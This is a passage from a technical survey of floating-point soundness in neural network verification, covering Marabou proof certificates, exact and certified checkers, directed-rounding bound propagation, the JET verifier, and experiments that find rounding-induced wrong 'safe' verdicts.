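| $h_1$ inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | $h_1 + h_2 - y$ | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | $h_1 + h_2 - y$ | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | $2x_1 + s_1 + s_2 - y$ | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The checker walks through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of the same ReLU, because a missing branch would leave some inputs unexamined. At each leaf it recomputes the total.

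The leaves with an inactive neuron also use the bound $h_i \le 2$, which doesn't follow from the equations alone, so the certificate proves it with a lemma. For $h_2$, the second equation gives $a_2 \le 2$, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. The lemma stores the vector for the linear step and names the ReLU rule, which must be on the checker's predefined list.

### Marabou's proofs

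Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, whose simplex solver only adds multiples of equations to one another. Every row of its tableau is therefore a combination of the original equations, and Marabou can keep track of the coefficients. It stores two vectors per variable, which record how the current lower and upper bounds follow from the original ones. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference between its two vectors is the certificate. Marabou updates these vectors in place, so their memory use doesn't grow with the number of times a run tightens bounds, which may be many thousands.

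Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and it returned "safe" for 113. The proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check, about one in 19,000. The failures affected 16 proofs, so 97 of the 113 (86%) checked completely. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 failed leaves infeasible in under 20 seconds, so Marabou was right that they had no solutions, even though its certificates for them were faulty. General-purpose SMT solvers do badly on whole ACAS Xu queries, but a single leaf is a much easier problem.

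Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The team had switched off several of Marabou's bound-tightening components because these couldn't yet produce proofs, so the slowdown relative to Marabou with those components on may be larger. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before proof production began.

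These checks were also inexact, because the C++ checker itself used floating-point arithmetic. It never divided, which helps with stability, but if the exact total at a leaf was zero or slightly positive, rounding could still make it negative, and the checker would accept an invalid proof.

### A checker with its own proof

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced the C++ checker with one that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of soundness. The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query at the root has no solution. Because Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, the theorem applies to the code that runs.

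A leaf with an accepted certificate has no solution, because the certificate gives a combination of the constraints that is negative for every assignment, while a solution would make it non-negative. Any solution of the root query would satisfy one branch of every split and so reach some leaf. If every leaf has an accepted certificate, the root query therefore has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues had to prove only the easy half of Farkas' lemma in Imandra, which is that a certificate rules out a solution. The other half, that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution, matters for completeness, but a checker can be sound without it.

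Exact checking is slow. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an early design with several checking modes that give up some reliability for speed. On average, the fully verified version takes about 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's verification and C++ checking combined.

### The size of the proofs

A proof stores one vector for every leaf and every lemma, and each vector has an entry for every equation. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out that a method with polynomial-size proofs for every safe network would imply that NP = coNP, and whether that equality holds is a major open problem.

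Some of the bulk is avoidable, because Marabou saves lemmas as it learns them, whether or not the final proof uses them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the unused ones by working backwards from each leaf. The total at a leaf depends on only one bound per variable, the upper bound if the variable's coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. In the table above, the leaf with both neurons active doesn't use the bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it doesn't need the lemmas behind them. The algorithm keeps the lemmas that a leaf uses, then repeats the analysis on their proofs. A further step looks for dependencies that the proof doesn't need.

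The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

Many tools speed up verification by replacing the network with a smaller abstract one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that proof-producing verifiers don't support this. They propose using an existing tool to prove the abstract network safe and separately proving that the abstraction is sound for the original network. They describe this work as preliminary.

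### Certificates for any solver

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes certificates that don't depend on a particular verifier. Besides the Farkas certificate for an infeasible system, there is an entailment certificate, which proves that every solution of $Av \le b$ also satisfies $c \cdot v \le \tau$. It consists of multipliers with

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} A = c^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} b \le \tau.$$

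A verifier can use these certificates to justify its intermediate bounds. For example, if a ReLU's input is $a = -2x - \tfrac15$ and $x \ge 0$, then adding $2 \cdot (-x \le 0)$ to $a + 2x \le -\tfrac15$ gives $a \le -\tfrac15$. The ReLU is therefore always inactive, and the checker can confirm this without trusting the verifier's preprocessing.

Entailment certificates also work when the margin is zero. If the small network must avoid $y > 2$, the leaf with both neurons active needs a proof of $y \le 2$, which is the inequality $x_1 \le 1$ multiplied by 2. Exact arithmetic can verify this proof, whereas a safe bound computed from inaccurate multipliers can be slightly above 2.

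Gokavarapu also proves that every infeasible system with $d$ variables has a Farkas certificate with at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, no matter how many inequalities the system has.

The paper remarks that a floating-point solver's multipliers "can be rationalized" but gives no procedure. Reading each binary64 number as a fraction fails in the example with $\tfrac13$. One remedy is to cancel the leftover term with a known bound. If $v \le 1$, adding $2^{-54}$ times this inequality makes the left side exactly 0 and uses only a little of the slack, since the right side stays close to $-\tfrac16$. The alternative is to use the solver's output only to identify which multipliers are nonzero, then solve $\lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0$ for them in fractions. In the example this gives $3\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, so $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 3$ work. For a large system, the exact solve can take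 a lot of computation.

Gokavarapu's examples have at most two ReLUs and are small enough to check by hand. There is no software or benchmark test, so it isn't known how large these certificates would be for a realistic network or how long they would take to check.

### Exact LP and MILP solvers

Some leaves have so little slack that approximate multipliers prove nothing. They need an exact LP solution, and iterative refinement is a way to get one from a floating-point solver. To solve $3v = 1$ with three decimal digits, for instance:

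1. Solve approximately, which gives $v = 0.333$.
2. Compute the error exactly: $1 - 3 \cdot 0.333 = 0.001$.
3. Magnify the error by 1,000 and solve again with the same coefficients. The equation $3d = 1$ gives $d = 0.333$.
4. Add the correction, scaled back down: $v = 0.333 + 0.000333 = 0.333333$.

Each round adds about three correct digits, although the solver never works with more than three. For an LP, the program refines both the solution and the multipliers, and only the error computation in step 2 has to be exact.

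The digits of a number like $\tfrac13$ never end, so the program eventually has to guess the fraction from an approximation. Two different fractions with denominators up to $D$ are at least $1/D^2$ apart, so at most one of them can be within $1/(2D^2)$ of the approximation. The program then substitutes this fraction into the original constraints and continues refining if it violates any of them.

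The amount of computation depends on how large the denominators get. If an LP solution comes from 300 equations whose coefficients are 24-bit whole numbers, Hadamard's bound on determinants allows denominators of about 8,400 bits, or 2,500 decimal digits. Actual denominators may be much smaller. But a network's weights have different exponents, so scaling them to whole numbers can take far more than 24 bits.

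An exact MILP solver uses exact LP solving or safe bounds for every subproblem in a branch-and-bound search. It also requires the variable $\delta$ in the ReLU encoding to be exactly 0 or 1, so an inactive neuron can't have a positive output. The big-M constants $l$ and $u$ still have to be valid bounds. The exact solver by Cook and colleagues, built on SCIP, came close to floating-point speed only when compared with basic branch and bound. Commercial solvers get much of their speed from presolve and additional inequalities, so an exact verifier would probably be slower still relative to those.

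Exact solvers make sense only where certificates that need less computation fail. In the Marabou experiment, which covered 113 queries, 77 leaves took under 20 seconds each, or less than 26 minutes in total.

### A Lipschitz certifier in exact fractions

Another option is to use a method simple enough that the verifier itself can be proved correct, which makes separate certificates unnecessary. James Tobler, Hira Syeda and Toby Murray presented such a certifier in 2025. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. As Murray explains, the certifier computes such a constant for the chosen class's lead over each rival. It declares an input robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if each lead is larger than its own $L\varepsilon$.

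The constants come from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of $W$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid $L$. In the small network both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so $L = 2$. The output at the input (0.5, −0.75) is 1.25, which is 1.25 below the forbidden region $y \ge 2.5$. Therefore, no input less than $1.25/2 = 0.625$ away from (0.5, −0.75) can be a counterexample.

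A program generally can't compute a spectral norm exactly, but an upper bound is still safe. Gram iteration produces upper bounds that approach the norm. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing $W$ by $W^{\mathsf T}W$ squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the norm of $W$, usually a tighter one. For the first layer of the small network, the bound starts at 2, falls to 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two, and approaches $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

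Each step computed in exact fractions roughly doubles the number of digits unless the program rounds intermediate results up. Murray describes the exact computation as prohibitively slow for larger networks, and later replaced it with a binary64 version that tracks rounding error and never underestimates the norm.

The certifier is sound for the real-number network but incomplete, because the product of the norms usually overestimates how much the output can change. In Murray's tests, it computed the leads from the outputs of a binary32 run of the network, so the leads included rounding error even though the certifier's own arithmetic was exact.

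### What still has to be trusted

An exact checker proves that the query it receives has no solution, but the verdict also depends on the program that translated the network file and the specification into that query. As with safe bounds, an invalid bound from floating-point preprocessing can exclude a counterexample before the proof begins, so the verdict can be wrong even if every step in the proof tree is correct.

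The checker's own proof still requires trust in the theorem prover and the machine that runs it. Connecting several tools adds more components to trust. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, to pass results from Marabou to a theorem prover for use in proofs about larger systems, such as a car with a neural controller. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust Vehicle's compiler, which might interpret a specification differently from the prover. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, which can be used to check whether the file has changed since verification but not how a machine will execute it.

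Even a certificate that passes an exact check applies only to the real-number network. For example, the small network has an exact proof that $y \le 2$, but its computed output can exceed 2 in binary32 with upward rounding.

A certificate can still apply to the deployed network if its margin is larger than the network's rounding error. In the proof tree for $y \ge 2.5$, every leaf has a total of −0.5, so the same vectors work for any threshold above 2. The exact output therefore never exceeds 2, and a rounding error below 0.5 can't raise it to 2.5.

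## Bound propagation with directed rounding

Bound propagation computes an enclosure of the network's possible values layer by layer. It needs only basic arithmetic and comparisons, so a verifier can round every step in the safe direction and does not need an exact checker to repeat the work afterwards. The enclosure is usually larger than the reachable set, so the verifier may have to split the problem or return "unknown".

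### Intervals

The simplest enclosure gives each neuron an interval. Suppose each value $z_j$ that enters a neuron lies between $\underline z_j$ and $\overline z_j$. The neuron's sum is smallest when values with positive weights are at their lower ends and values with negative weights are at their upper ends:

$$\underline a = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\,\underline z_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j\,\overline z_j.$$

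The formula for the largest sum, $\overline a$, swaps the lower and upper ends. The verifier rounds every product and addition down when it computes $\underline a$, and up when it computes $\overline a$.

Suppose a machine that keeps two significant decimal digits computes bounds on $a = 0.33 z_1 + 0.77 z_2$, with both inputs between 0.5 and 1.1. For the lower bound, it rounds the products 0.165 and 0.385 down to 0.16 and 0.38, which add up to 0.54. For the upper bound, it rounds 0.363 and 0.847 up to 0.37 and 0.85, then rounds their sum, 1.22, up to 1.3. The resulting interval, [0.54, 1.3], contains the exact range, [0.55, 1.21].

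To prove that this always works for the real-number network, we start with the lower end. A product rounded down is at most the exact product, which is at most $w_j z_j$ for every allowed $z_j$. Suppose the verifier's running total $s$ is at most the exact running total $S$, and its next product $p$ is at most the exact term $t$. Rounding $s + p$ down gives at most $s + p \le S + t$, so the new total is still a lower bound. By induction, $\underline a$ is at most the exact sum. The same argument with upward rounding shows that $\overline a$ is at least the exact sum. ReLU never decreases as its input grows and causes no rounding, so the interval from $\max(0, \underline a)$ to $\max(0, \overline a)$ contains the neuron's output. Repeating this for every layer, from an input box whose ends the verifier has rounded outward, encloses the network's outputs.

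The proof doesn't depend on the order in which the verifier adds the terms, as Szász and colleagues also show. An upper end that overflows becomes infinity, which is a valid but useless bound.

Intervals take very little computation. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) split each weight matrix into its positive and negative entries, so that a whole layer needs only a few matrix products. But intervals ignore how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. For the same reason, intervals give [0, 4] for the small network's output instead of [0, 2].

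### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope tracks such dependencies by writing each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise variables, each between −1 and 1. If a variable appears in two neurons, adding or subtracting the neurons combines its coefficients, so $x - x$ is exactly 0. In real arithmetic, zonotopes represent the effect of affine layers exactly. A neuron's bounds are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

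An undecided ReLU isn't affine, so the verifier has to enclose it. If its input $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, let $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. Then

$$\lambda a \;\le\; \max(0, a) \;\le\; \lambda (a - l).$$

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepZ, a verifier built on zonotopes. DeepZ bounds a ReLU between two parallel lines, the upper of which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the input interval. A new noise variable covers the gap between the lines. DeepZ also handles smooth activation functions.

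For the small network, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and each hidden neuron is $h_i = a_i/2 + \tfrac12 + \varepsilon_i/2$, with its own noise variable $\varepsilon_i$. Adding the two gives

$$y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12 \varepsilon_1 + \tfrac12 \varepsilon_2,$$

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is better than the interval's 4, but the lower bound is worse, because the parallel band allows a ReLU to be negative.

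DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) instead gives each neuron an interval, plus a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. For an undecided ReLU, the upper bound is the same line as before. The lower bound is either $h \ge 0$ or $h \ge a$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Both lower bounds are valid, but keeping both would make the number of constraints grow too quickly in later layers.

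DeepPoly bounds a neuron by back-substitution. It starts with the neuron's affine formula and substitutes the bounds of the previous layer, then those of the layer before, until only inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron by its upper bound if the coefficient is positive and by its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. For $y = h_1 + h_2$ this gives $y \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, the same bound as the MILP relaxation. For $h_1 - h_2$, the second coefficient is negative, so DeepPoly uses $h_2 \ge 0$ and gets $h_1 - h_2 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$. CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, propagates linear bounds in much the same way.

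| Enclosure | Range of $y$ in the small network |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | [0, 3] |
| Exact reachable set | [0, 2] |

### Rounding in the coefficients

A verifier computes the coefficients of its zonotopes and linear bounds, and ordinary rounding of those coefficients can make the zonotopes and bounds invalid. Suppose a ReLU has an input $a$ between −2 and 1 and an output $h$. The upper bound is $h \le \lambda(a + 2)$, with slope $\lambda = \tfrac13$. The nearest binary64 number to $\tfrac13$ is $(1 - 2^{-54})/3$, which is slightly too small. With this rounded slope, the bound at $a = 1$ is $h \le 1 - 2^{-54}$, which excludes the ReLU's actual output of 1.

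To fix this, the verifier stores each coefficient as an interval that contains the exact value, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. These intervals define a family of lines that includes the correct one, and the verifier uses the worst case over the family when it computes a range.

This also fixes the star algorithm's failure on the network with weights of $2^{53}$, where rounding to nearest turned the coefficient $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ into 0. With directed rounding, the coefficient is the interval [0, 2], so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The verifier can't rule out the forbidden outputs, so it returns "unknown" instead of a wrong "safe".

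### Miné's error terms

Interval coefficients account for rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic, so the resulting bounds hold for the real-number network. To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also add an error term for each operation the network rounds. The usual method comes from program analysis. Miné developed it in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (2004) to prove that embedded control software never overflows or divides by zero.

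Miné replaces every rounded operation by the exact operation plus an error that could be anything within known limits. For an addition in binary32, the computed result satisfies

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \;\in\; [1-\eta,\, 1+\eta]\,x_1 + [1-\eta,\, 1+\eta]\,x_2 + [-\mu,\, \mu],$$

where $\oplus$ is the machine's addition, $\eta = 2^{-23}$ and $\mu = 2^{-149}$. The relative error $\eta$ is twice the unit roundoff, so the formula holds in every rounding mode. The constant $\mu$, the smallest positive binary32 number, covers underflow, where the relative bound fails.

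The right-hand side contains only real arithmetic. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes this as going from a deterministic calculation on floating-point numbers to a nondeterministic one on real numbers. Back-substitution needs this change because it rearranges sums and collects terms, which isn't valid for floating-point expressions but is valid once each rounding error has its own term.

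When both neurons are active, applying the formula to all three additions in the small network gives an upper bound on $y$ just over $2 + 2^{-20}$. The true worst case must be below this, and the input $(1, 2^{-30})$ with upward rounding did produce a smaller value, $2 + 2^{-22}$. The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes every operation has its largest possible error in the worst direction.

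Without error terms, the verifier's number format matters. Miné points out that plain interval arithmetic can miss the program's result if the analysis uses a more precise format than the program. For example, a verifier that evaluates $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in binary64 with perfect directed rounding gets the interval [1, 1], while a binary32 network adding from left to right gets 0. With error terms, the network's format determines $\eta$ and $\mu$, and the verifier can use any convenient format.

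DeepZ uses Miné's technique. Szász and colleagues note that its intervals for a plain sum are therefore strictly wider than those from ordinary interval arithmetic.

### GPUPoly

GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) write back-substitution as a series of matrix products. Each step multiplies a matrix of coefficients, covering all the bounds the verifier is working on, by the weights of the next layer down. For $n$ affine layers of at most $N$ neurons, this takes on the order of $n^2 N^3$ operations, because every layer's neurons need bounds and each bound is substituted back through all the earlier layers.

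GPUPoly computes with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. GPUs compute matrix products efficiently, but mostly through standard libraries (BLAS) that work on single numbers and don't round the two ends separately. GPUPoly therefore uses its own multiply-and-add operation and a matrix product built around it. Floating-point soundness doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

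Murray examined GPUPoly's source code to see what its guarantee covers. GPUPoly rounds each product to nearest, moves it outward to the next representable number, and adds it to a total with directed rounding. It includes no separate error term for the network's additions, because the analysis performs them in the same format and rounds them outward. The guarantee therefore covers only executions in the format used for the analysis. ERAN, the package that contains GPUPoly, always passes it binary64 data, so a user who deploys the network in binary32 gets a guarantee about a binary64 execution unless they change the code.

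In Murray's tests on five image classifiers, accounting for binary64 rounding changed no verdicts, but the binary32 analysis proved almost nothing on four of them. Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly covers every rounding mode and order of operations, but Szász and colleagues dispute claims of this kind.

GPUPoly is fast despite the extra arithmetic. On one digit classifier with 88,000 neurons, DeepPoly on a CPU took a median of 271 seconds per image, and GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds. GPUPoly saves time partly by stopping back-substitution for a neuron as soon as its interval excludes zero, since the ReLU can then be represented exactly. On a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons, it proved robustness for 229 images at a median of 34.5 milliseconds each. But this network's training had made it easy to verify, and the network classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly.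 Verification of a smaller 18-layer network, which wasn't trained for provable robustness, took a median of 397 seconds per image.

### PyRAT and the verifiers without directed rounding

PyRAT, developed at the French research organisation CEA, combines intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds. Lemesle and colleagues describe a sound mode that uses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation. They present this as soundness for real arithmetic, so it accounts for rounding in PyRAT's own calculations but not in the deployed network. Users can switch this mode off for speed.

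PyRAT's sound mode works only on a CPU. Tsao and Talbot explain that the GPU version relies on PyTorch, which provides no control over rounding. GPUs can round in either direction, as they do in GPUPoly, so the obstacle is PyTorch. On a CPU, the program has to switch the processor's rounding mode repeatedly, which is slow.

Most widely used verifiers do none of this. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, describe the CROWN family as evaluating its final formulas with interval arithmetic. The underlying bounds are valid in real arithmetic, but an implementation needs outward rounding to keep them valid. The wrong verdicts in Tsao and Talbot's experiment, described below, suggest that α,β-CROWN's default configuration does not use it.

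### Certified radii that are too large

Some certifiers return a radius $R$ instead of checking a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, and guarantee that every input within $R$ of the given one has the same classification. If rounding makes the computed radius larger than the true one, there may be counterexamples between the two radii. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searches for them.

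The clearest case is a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is exactly

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Suppose the numerator is 2 and $w = (1, 1)$, so the true radius is $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. A machine that keeps three significant decimal digits rounds $\sqrt2$ to 1.41 and then $2/1.41$ to 1.42. A point at distance 1.418 in the direction of the boundary is past the boundary but inside the certified radius of 1.42.

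The attack likewise finds the direction in which the boundary is closest and moves the input that way by the computed radius. It then searches thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs for one that the classifier labels differently. For a ReLU network, the attack gets the direction from the affine function for the current activation pattern, which it recomputes as the input moves.

Measuring the distance to the resulting input also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues count successes in two ways. In the weak model, the distance computed in ordinary floating point must be at most the certified radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance must be at most the certified radius.

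| Target | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear digit classifiers (45 models) | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% | Not tested |
| MILP solver, ordinary network | 15.83% | Not tested |
| MILP solver, network with all ReLUs active | 60.76% | Not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. Successes under the strong model are better evidence, because a success under the weak model may only mean that the distance was rounded down. In that case, the input lies outside the certified radius and does not contradict the certificate.

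The rates for neural networks may also partly reflect errors other than rounding. These verifiers accept or reject a radius that the user supplies, so the attack first searched in steps of $10^{-5}$ for an input just across the decision boundary, then asked the verifier to certify its distance from the original input. The MILP solver's tolerance of around $10^{-6}$ may explain some of its wrong answers better than rounding does. Randomised smoothing, which estimates a radius by classifying many noisy copies of an input, was also attacked. The attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of images with 100 copies but at most 4.79% with 10,000, so much of the effect is probably sampling error.

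Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error reaches about 1,000, so a fixed margin such as 0.1 would fail. The relative error in that example is still tiny, because the radii exceed $10^{16}$.

To fix this, they replace each operation in the certifier with its outward-rounded interval version and return the lower end of the final interval. In the three-digit example, the machine rounds $\sqrt2$ up to 1.42 and $2/1.42$ down to 1.40, which is a safe radius. They prove that this works for any certifier that is sound in real arithmetic and whose operations all have such interval versions. On the random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to zero in both models. The proof covers only the certifier's arithmetic,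 so rounding in the classifier could still change the predicted class just inside a safe radius.

### Where splitting stops helping

With exact arithmetic, branch and bound turns an incomplete bound into a complete verifier if splitting eventually makes every bound exact. Directed rounding adds looseness that doesn't shrink with the box.

Suppose the small network's forbidden region is $y > 2$, so that the property holds with zero margin, and the intervals use binary32. Splitting can at best reduce the input box to a single point, and at the point $(1, 2^{-30})$ upward rounding still gives $y$ an upper bound of $2 + 2^{-22}$. Splitting therefore cannot prove the property, and no counterexample exists in real arithmetic, so the only verdict the method can justify is "unknown".

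Binary64 intervals would settle this point, but not $(1, 2^{-60})$. The verifier can still, in principle, prove a property whose margin is larger than the accumulated rounding error. Like Charon, it is therefore complete for the real-number network only up to a margin, but here the margin depends partly on the number format and the size of the network's values.

The search also needs a stopping rule. Two neighbouring floating-point numbers have no representable midpoint between them, so the computed midpoint rounds to one of the two and the split produces the same interval again. A verifier without a width limit could repeat this split forever. Splitting on ReLUs avoids that loop, but a case with every ReLU fixed may still need an exact certificate.

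### JET

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a verifier that combines directed rounding with a search designed to be complete. It runs on CPUs and GPUs. JET treats the network as a system of constraints, with a variable for each value and an interval for each variable. A ReLU is the constraint $h = \max(0, a)$. Unlike the MILP encoding, this requires no 0-or-1 variable, so no integrality tolerance can let an inactive neuron produce a positive output.

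JET narrows the intervals with propagators, each of which takes one constraint and removes values that can't satisfy it. For $a = b + c$, the propagator intersects the interval of $a$ with that of $b + c$, the interval of $b$ with that of $a - c$, and the interval of $c$ with that of $a - b$, rounding each computed interval outward. A propagator never enlarges an interval or removes a solution.

The forbidden region is one of the constraints, so information flows backwards from the output as well as forwards from the input. This can make plain intervals surprisingly effective. In the small network with $y \ge 2.5$ forbidden, propagation alone proves safety:

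1. Going forwards, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in [0, 2] and $y$ in [2.5, 4].
2. Since $h_2 \le 2$, $h_1$ must be at least 0.5, and likewise $h_2$. Both ReLUs are therefore active, with $a_1, a_2 \ge 0.5$.
3. From $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 \le 1$, it follows that $x_2 \ge -0.5$. From $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$, it follows that $x_2 \le 0.5$.
4. Now $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at most 1.5, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ must be at least 1. The same reasoning as in step 3 forces $x_2 = 0$.
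5. Then $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at most 1 and $y$ is at most 2, which contradicts $y \ge 2.5$.

Propagation is slower when the margin is smaller. If the forbidden region is $y \ge 2 + m$, each round lowers the upper limit on $h_1$ and $h_2$ by $m$, so the proof takes about $1/m$ rounds. When $m$ is below $2^{-22}$, binary32 can't represent $2 + m$, so outward rounding lowers the threshold to 2 and propagation removes nothing.

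When propagation stalls, JET runs the network on the midpoint of the input box. If the output is forbidden, JET returns "unsafe". Otherwise it halves the widest input interval and continues with both parts. It splits only the inputs, because they determine all other values in the network. If JET can't decide a box that is no wider than $10^{-6}$ in any direction, it marks the box as unknown. It returns "safe" only if the search ends with no counterexample and no unknown boxes.

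The limit of $10^{-6}$ is well above the scale of rounding error. Near 1, an interval of that width contains about eight binary32 numbers, or 4.5 billion binary64 numbers. Users can lower the limit to settle more cases, but the search may already be very large. Cutting an interval of width 2 to below $10^{-6}$ takes 21 halvings, so five such inputs could produce up to $2^{105}$ boxes if propagation eliminated none.

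Tsao and Talbot ran JET on the same nine instances as α,β-CROWN, which gave wrong verdicts on two of them. The instances come from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer. Half of the benchmark's 100 instances are safe. Each tool had five minutes per instance and ran with attack stages turned off. The table combines the CPU and GPU results where they were the same.

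| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU (sound mode) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong verdict was "safe" for a network where NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET all found a counterexample. PyRAT's GPU version gave two wrong verdicts, both on instances where the sound CPU version timed out. This is consistent with rounding error as the cause but can't confirm it, because the CPU version gave no answer. On one instance, α,β-CROWN returned "safe" on the CPU and "unknown" on the GPU, which also suggests that small numerical differences affected the result.

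The experiment provides little evidence about JET's own soundness. Both of its answers were counterexamples, so it could not have made the kind of mistake that directed rounding prevents, which is a wrong "safe" verdict. Trusting a "safe" verdict from JET depends on the argument that its propagators never remove a solution, and on the code implementing them correctly. NeuralSAT, which does no rounding analysis, solved four times as many instances without an error.

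Tsao and Talbot give two likely reasons for the timeouts. To suit the GPU, JET breaks every constraint into pieces with at most three variables, so a weighted sum with hundreds of terms becomes hundreds of small constraints. Plain intervals also lose the dependencies between neurons. They plan to find a better way to break up the sums and to replace the intervals with enclosures that keep those dependencies.

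## Bounding the rounding error of the network itself

Exact certificates and directed rounding can ensure that a verdict is correct for the real-number network. Applying that verdict to the deployed floating-point network requires a proven bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs.

### Searching next to the boundary

Jia and Rinard looked for wrong "safe" verdicts in ordinary trained networks. On a typical test image, the correct class leads by far more than the network's tiny rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard began by making images that the verifier only just accepts.

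Their target was MIPVerify with the Gurobi solver, and they attacked two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The attack has three steps:

1. **Darken the image.** Multiply every pixel by the same factor, and use repeated calls to MIPVerify to find a factor where its answer changes. The image it still calls robust and the one it rejects differ in brightness by less than $10^{-7}$.
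2. **Find the worst neighbour.** Within the allowed distance of the accepted image, find the image where the right class has the smallest lead. MIPVerify supplies it: if the required lead is raised slightly above the minimum, the solver returns such an image as a counterexample.
3. **Shake it.** Add random changes of at most $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to small patches of pixels, and keep each change that lowers the lead on the deployed network. Repeat this for 1,000 passes.

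The changes in the third step hardly affect the real-number network, but each one produces a new set of rounding errors, and eventually one of these sets may make the lead negative.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset against five PyTorch implementations of the convolution layers. Of the 320 cases, 82 gave a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out:

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
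|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's algorithm runs faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which makes it the easiest to attack. Most failures came from the second step, where the solver timed out or its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting image had a lead below $8.3 \cdot 10^{-7}$ on the deployed network. In 18 of them, the network already misclassified the starting image.

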